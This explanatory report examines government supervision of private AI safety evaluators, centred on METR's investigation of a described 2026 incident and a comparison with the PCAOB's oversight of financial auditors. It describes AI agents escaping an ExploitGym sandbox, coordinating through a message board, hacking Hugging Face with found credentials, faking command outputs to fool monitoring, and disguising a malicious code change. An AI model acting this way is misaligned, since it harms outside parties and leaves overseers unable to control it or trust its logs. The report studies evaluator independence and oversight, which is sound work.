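# Government supervision of private AI safety evaluators

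## Who private AI evaluators are and why they may need a supervisor

Private AI evaluators are nonprofits and businesses that check the safety of other companies' AI models. They mainly evaluate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Evaluators were relatively obscure until July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, six large technology companies had pledged to work with outside evaluators, California had enacted two laws about them, and a bill to license them was before Congress.

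Someone has to know whether evaluators' findings are sound if companies, lawmakers and the public are to rely on them. Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and they can make honest mistakes. One proposal is to create a supervisor, a government body with permanent staff that checks the evaluators.

### What evaluators do

Evaluators typically test a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Often they want to know what the model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known evaluator, gives models long tasks in software, research and cybersecurity and measures how far they get without a person directing each step. It also tests whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources, according to Business Standard's *What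 is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If a model does well in hacking or biology tests, its developer may add safeguards, such as making it refuse certain requests from the general public.

In other tests, evaluators look for harmful behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. These results are harder to interpret because a model may recognise the test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that researchers were losing the ability to test how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the test. He still thinks current models do not seem to be gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, and that the evidence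 for this is fairly strong.

Evaluators also examine the developer itself. They can check whether its staff follow the company's own safety rules, and after an incident they can reconstruct what happened. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR investigates incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the AI's behaviour. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack together.

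OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety, and lists "protect against blind spots" among their benefits. By that definition, the evaluator starts from a claim the developer has already made.

### The organisations, their money and their bargaining power

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022. It is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC (2026) reported that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing. Commitments and reported contributions are not strictly comparable, but the growth is plain. Hiring has lagged behind funding, and Barnes has said that METR struggles to find enough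 researchers, according to Business Standard.

Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which researchers call scheming. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for analysing what AI agents do and reviews the tests that developers run on their own models. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models' abilities in biology. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Vals AI, a company, builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The consulting firm Accenture does evaluations through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The specialist firms are all far smaller than developers that have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Kevin Werbach,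 who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

Evaluators differ in who pays them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership that began in December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. Anthropic has said that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

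Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for future access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws on evaluators, who said that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Her remark is second-hand and names nobody. SecureBio has reported a more concrete case. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with a model named Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining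 power".

### Registration, accreditation, licensing and supervision

A government can recognise an evaluator in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Suppose a few biologists set up a firm to test whether AI models help people make dangerous pathogens.

To register, a firm puts its name, owners and line of work on a public list, without anyone judging the quality of its tests. To accredit a firm, an outside body compares its staff and methods with a written standard and finds it competent. A licence is government permission to do the work, which might include issuing reports that a law requires of developers, and government can withdraw it. American bills and laws use the name "independent verification organization", or IVO, for an evaluator that government has licensed or designated.

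The firm could pass all of this in its first year and then grow careless. Supervision means continuing to check the firm after admission. An official reads a sample of its reports, repeats one of its tests, asks why a finding in the draft is missing from the final version, and returns the following year. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, the policy nonprofit that introduced the IVO framework in 2025. He told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

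He worries about capture, the drift of an evaluator towards the interests of those it checks. Money can cause it, and so can dependence on access or familiarity. Even without a bribe, the biologists might soften a sentence because they like the developer's staff and want to test the next model too. A supervisor can be captured in the same way.

A blind spot is a kind of flaw that an evaluator misses because of its methods, access, remit or incentives. If the biologists see only the released version of a model, they will miss flaws in the versions the developer keeps for internal use, however good their biology. A captured evaluator develops blind spots, but an honest and independent one can have them too.

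### What developers promised in 2026 and what they have done

Most evaluators have worked from outside the company, testing a model for some days before its release. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside the company and can follow a model through training. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". In mid-September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

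On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report.

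Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

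These are the best terms Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

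OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company connected them to its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There are four assessors, each with its own terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it lists its questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control over them, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
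- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment over six weeks from early December. It takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.
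- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, one of the four, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It otherwise keeps editorial control, and it will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

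Apollo's contact with staff is also limited. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, considers this a serious loss because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also noted that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

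Some employees may hesitate to communicate with outside evaluators. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people over their handling of sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes their account.

The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of the four assessors but observed that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they examine.

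### Leicht's argument for a supervisor

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, discussed the weakness of such voluntary arrangements in a September 2026 essay, before either company had settled its terms. He wants the American government to back the evaluators and secure their access, so that it can send someone into a company after an incident and have someone there the rest of the time. The evaluators would have little power of their own. They would inform and advise, and the government would have to decide on any further step.

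Expertise is only part of his case for using private bodies. Several departments are competing for control of AI policy, and evaluators could serve whichever one wins. He also thinks a permanent presence inside private companies too intrusive for government officials. The part of his argument that leads back to government runs as follows:

1. The government lacks the talent and expertise to examine frontier developers itself. The National Security Agency can run some evaluations. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has capable people, but departmental politics hamper it.
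2. Evaluators have the expertise and already know the developers' staff and habits. Government should therefore empower them.
3. That same familiarity makes evaluators less likely to confront their hosts, and it leaves them with blind spots. A government mandate would help, since developers could no longer choose whether to face evaluation, but the social ties would remain.
4. Rotating evaluators and enlarging the field would reduce the problem without removing it.
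5. The government that empowers evaluators must therefore oversee them, and for this it will need "some executive capacity after all".
6. Overseeing evaluators is still "a bit easier" than overseeing training runs, the computations that produce a model or train it further.

Leicht starts from the government's lack of expertise but concludes that it needs some. He does not say what the capacity would consist of. In practice it would mean permanent staff with money, access and legal powers, all in place before an incident occurs. He calls the oversight of evaluators an open problem, "especially in the long run", and gives the comparison with training runs only one sentence.

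## METR's 2026 investigation inside OpenAI

Leicht complained that evaluators get "all of six days" to investigate an incident, referring to METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), described their terms, data and doubts in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their account lets readers see where they depended on the company they were investigating, and which of those dependences a supervisor could have addressed.

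### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

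According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Wijk and colleagues put its share at about 5%.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal service they installed software from, and on 8 July one of them started the message board that most of them came to use. Flaws in Artifactory also let them reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public web. The next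 day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut them out.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and announced this a day later (OpenAI, 2026). METR was already arguing that independent researchers should, ideally, investigate the most serious incidents of this kind (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening.

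### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises: two days from the evening of 29 July, then 5 and 6 August, then 15 and 16 August. OpenAI had originally agreed to two days. The investigators did much of their writing and revising elsewhere before publishing on 26 August. They explain in a footnote that they could not confirm who had given an agent its orders, because they were off the premises when they added the anecdote.

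The agreement listed seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), give a narrower window of 7 to 13 July. The difference is small in practice, since virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

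The agreement excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators also left out three topics that METR had said such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

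OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. It also could not run new experiments on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

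METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited raw quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were allowed to state publicly whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

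METR took no payment. It did accept free API credits, which pay for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

### Findings, and two disagreements with OpenAI

About 1,200 agents used the message board in the period METR studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents trying to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

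Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be checked for cheating, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Most of the agents had little need of stolen answers, because within hours of starting the message board the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

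OpenAI published its own report the same day and still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR had not seen the report beforehand, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims.

The two reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked the output of a command. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It may have meant different logs from the transcripts it gave METR. Before publication, a supervisor could have compared the two passages and asked OpenAI which logs it meant, which would have taken little time and required no access to a model.

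The investigators say that the faked outputs they noticed were small, obvious tests and that they may have missed subtler ones. They could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether agents managed to rewrite their records after 13 July, when the period under review ended.

OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most serious facts about its conduct. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 19 July agents from another internal model gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing both events, but METR had no authority to examine either. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, though CrowdStrike's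 role was to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

### Access by invitation

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so nobody could tell what share of the attack they covered. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set, but offered to proceed without the extra data if it could state the limitation. OpenAI chose that option because gathering the data would have taken substantial extra time.

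During the second visit the team tested how complete its data was. It took a random sample of messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, looked for the agents that had written them, and found three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to agents in the set.

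The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully faked outputs. METR would have missed one of its main findings under the original two-day plan. OpenAI was generous to extend the work, and METR was right to keep asking, but the company had no obligation to agree.

A supervisor could have read the 3 August proposal, repeated the sampling and told the public how much was missing. It would have needed legal powers over OpenAI as well as METR to obtain the fuller data in the first week.

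The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which permanently erased parts of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in a way that mattered, but cannot rule it out.

### Free computing

METR estimates that it used $400,000 in credits over the six days, and *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Senator Jerry McNerney's California State Senate page, gives the same figure. That is well under 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR announced in August, so METR could probably have paid it, and a government could certainly reimburse a bill of that size.

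OpenAI provided other help that would have been harder to buy. At first the investigators could process 40 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. It also removed the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been interfering with the analysis. Only the developer can make these changes for an evaluator using its models.

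A supervisor could check whether the credits came with conditions, whether OpenAI could see what the investigators asked the model, and which lines of inquiry the investigators dropped. METR partly answers the last question itself. It ran twelve automated searches across all the transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of them, including the final search for agents evading security monitoring. By the end, people's time seems to have been scarcer than computing, and reimbursing the credits would not have fixed that shortage.

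### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, and 122 of the transcripts in the final set were records of Sol agents. This is a closer overlap than the news item on McNerney's page describes, which is that the analysis model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

One of the investigators' analysis agents missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first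 may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR's conclusion about why the agents attacked Hugging Face relies heavily on Sol's summaries and searches, although the team also read selected passages itself.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had allowed the team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* to use Anthropic's Claude or models that anyone can download. A supervisor could have required the team to run one of these models on a sample of the transcripts, compared its results with Sol's, and had people read the passages where the two disagreed. That would have been a good test of Sol's reliability, though both models could make the same error.

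People could not have checked everything. A million tokens of ordinary English take a person about 50 hours to read, and many of the transcripts ran to several million. The investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

### The wish to be invited back

In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A METR staff member also spoke of "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing.

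METR contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack and spent pages on the weaknesses of its own evidence, including those caused by OpenAI's terms. One LessWrong commenter therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could call the result independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse METR access next time. But METR admitted in the footnote that its relationship with OpenAI influenced the text, and an outsider cannot tell by how much.

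METR sent OpenAI successive drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments, redactions or edits on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. A supervisor could have compared the drafts to see whether any finding had become milder, and asked why. The drafts would not have shown what the investigators had left out from the start. OpenAI invited METR back for the embedded assessments in November.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

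The investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data and how its models tended to behave, and they describe these researchers as forthcoming. Such conversations could become harder because OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom say they were dismissed over how they had communicated with evaluators.

OpenAI's explanation, that the dismissals concerned the handling of sensitive information, is at least partly compatible with theirs, because a message to an evaluator can contain such information. Much depends on what the employees sent, whether the evaluator had permission to receive it, and how OpenAI has treated similar disclosures to other people. A supervisor could settle these questions if it could obtain the messages and personnel records and interview the people involved in confidence. Authority over evaluators alone would not be enough,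 because OpenAI holds most of the records.

OpenAI's November rule on Apollo Research's contact with employees gives staff a clearer idea of what the company allows. It also means an employee with a complaint about OpenAI cannot discuss it privately with the assessors unless the company has already approved the contact.

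## Financial auditors and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

American financial auditors have worked since 2002 under the kind of arrangement that Leicht wants for AI. They are private firms that check the accounts of publicly traded companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has permanent staff, checks the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that policymakers create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not all of them endorse every proposal.

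The Board has found a great deal of poor auditing and has probably made audits better. It has also lost control of its inspection plans, let a very bad auditor keep working for years, and nearly been abolished.

### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Before 2002, American auditors mostly supervised themselves. The large firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and no large firm ever failed a review. A panel that the profession funded oversaw the reviews.

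Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept large debts off its books through partnerships that its finance chief ran, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, began asking questions, Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents. Deloitte finished its review of Andersen around the time of the bankruptcy and passed the firm.

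A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. That month, WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, admitted to billions of dollars of false bookkeeping. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a few weeks later. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act assigned the Board to inspect the auditors of public companies, replacing reviews by the auditors' competitors. It banned auditors from selling several other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, and required the partners in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. Companies still pay their own auditors, as they did before the Act.

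### How the Board checks an auditor

A firm must register with the Board before it can audit a public company. The Board can refuse an application or revoke a registration, so registration is in effect a licence.

The Board also writes the auditing standards, which cover matters such as how much evidence an auditor needs before signing an opinion and what the auditor must document. A new standard takes effect only if the SEC approves it.

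The Board inspects firms with 100 or more public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Six firms are currently in the annual group. The inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm has no say. They pick a few at random and most because something looks risky, such as a recent merger or an unusual way of recording sales.

For each audit they choose, inspectors read the working papers, which record what the auditors did and what evidence they found, and question the people who did the work. Inspectors usually concentrate on the difficult parts of the papers and do not repeat the audit. If something seems to be missing, they describe it on a comment form and the firm answers in writing.

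The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. A finding there means the audit firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to dispute it with the Board, which can change the text. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review a finding. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the Board for 12 years, describes these steps in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

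The Board then publishes part of the report, which describes the deficient audits without naming the companies audited. It withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality-control system (the procedures for training staff and catching mistakes) and gives the firm 12 months to fix the problems. If the firm does so, the Board never publishes these criticisms. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to act, but investors can rely for a year on an auditor whose weaknesses the Board already knows about.

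For serious violations, the Board can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individuals from auditing. Disciplinary hearings are normally private, and a firm can usually keep working while its case is pending.

The Board has much weaker powers over the companies themselves. It can ask a company for documents about an audit, but if the company refuses, it needs the SEC to issue a subpoena. METR's investigation at OpenAI raised the same difficulty. In finance, Congress dealt with this by placing the Board under the SEC, which already had power over the companies.

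The SEC also has a great deal of power over the Board. It appoints the five members and reviews the Board's penalties. It approves both the Board's budget and the fee that pays for it, as set out in the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The SEC could once remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2010.

### Staff, money and deficiency rates

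The Board had 864 staff in December 2025 and expected to have 817 a year later, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, down 9.4% from 2025. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the Board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent.

The Board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee. For 2026 the fee totaled $306 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest, according to the SEC (2026). A company that dislikes an inspection report cannot reduce its share, nor can an auditor pay the Board more for a favorable report.

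The best-known measure of the Board's findings is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding. The table combines rates from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025), the PCAOB and, for 2025, Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit about 80% of the American stock market by value.

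| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The other two firms that the Board inspects every year, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

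The 39% deficiency rate for 2024 covers only the audits that were inspected, so it can't be taken as the rate for all audits. A hypothetical firm performs 1,000 audits, of which 100 are difficult and 900 are routine. It makes a serious mistake in 30% of the difficult audits and 2% of the routine ones, so 48 audits, or just under 5%, are deficient. If inspectors choose 40 difficult audits and 10 routine ones, they can expect to find about 12 deficient audits, a rate of 24%. If they choose 25 of each kind the following year, the expected rate falls to 16%, although the firm has not improved.

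A deficient audit does not always mean that the accounts were wrong, since the auditor may have failed to check a figure that happened to be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, makes this point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, noting that only one of the 312 audits the Board reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. That is some reassurance, but companies restate only the errors that somebody finds, and an auditor who gathers too little evidence is less likely to find any.

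### Whether inspection improves audits

Some foreign governments long refused to let the Board's inspectors in, even though local firms audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals to compare foreign companies on American exchanges whose auditors the Board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not.

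The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year, and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having adjusted their profits to look better. But a government that shuts out American inspectors may also have weak regulators of its own, which could explain part of the difference.

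China was the most important of the countries closed to the Board's inspectors until it gave them access in 2022. They began with KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. That rate was far above the 26% they found at the Big Four in the United States that year, though the sample was small and not random.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 American auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They had been worse than the small auditors that stayed, judging by how much they had avoided reviews and inspections and how severe the reports on them were. Their former clients' next auditors were more likely to warn that the client might not survive. Inspection seems to have improved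 auditing partly by driving out firms that did not expect to pass, though the Act also placed other burdens on small firms.

Large companies must have an auditor report on their internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox also compared audit firms with each other and with themselves over time. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's internal control audits, the firm told more clients that their controls did not work.

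The auditors issued more of these opinions to companies whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that they had become better at spotting real problems and were not merely protecting themselves. They also charged more, presumably because they were doing more work.

None of these studies was an experiment, and all measure audit quality indirectly, through signs such as warnings and restatements. But they use quite different comparisons, and their results point in the same direction. It is reasonable to believe inspection has improved audits, though it is hard to say by how much.

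### Stolen lists at KPMG

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when it hired an employee of the Board in 2015. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years KPMG obtained more lists from inside the Board. Its staff reviewed the listed audits again and revised the working papers, although the firm had already signed its opinions.

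The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it within the firm. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG auditors were cheating on their training exams.

The Board's inspections depended on firms not knowing which files it would open. The Board also recruited from the firms it inspected and lost staff to them, as any supervisor of a specialised trade is likely to do. An employee who hopes to work for a firm next year has a reason to help it now. The leak would have improved KPMG's inspection results, and the public would have mistaken this for better auditing.

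### An auditor that kept working

In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm with a very large number of clients, including Donald Trump's media company. The SEC found that the firm had deliberately ignored the Board's standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier years and changed the dates, and some papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and hundreds of companies had to find another auditor.

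The Board had already inspected BF Borgers and reported serious deficiencies in its audits. But a critical report does not stop a firm from taking on clients, and some companies may even have seen such a report as a sign that the firm was cheap and undemanding. The Board had the power to revoke the firm's registration, but in the end the SEC acted instead.

In both cases, auditors falsified or improved the papers that inspectors rely on. Inspectors can tell from the file when a step is missing, but it is much harder to tell when a recorded step never happened unless they ask the client or the bank.

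### The attempt to abolish the Board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian found that it broke the rules for budget bills.

The Board has changed considerably since then without any change in the law. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. That year the Board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before she left and five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in fines came during her tenure. The drop is steep, even allowing for the ordinary delays that a change of leadership can cause.

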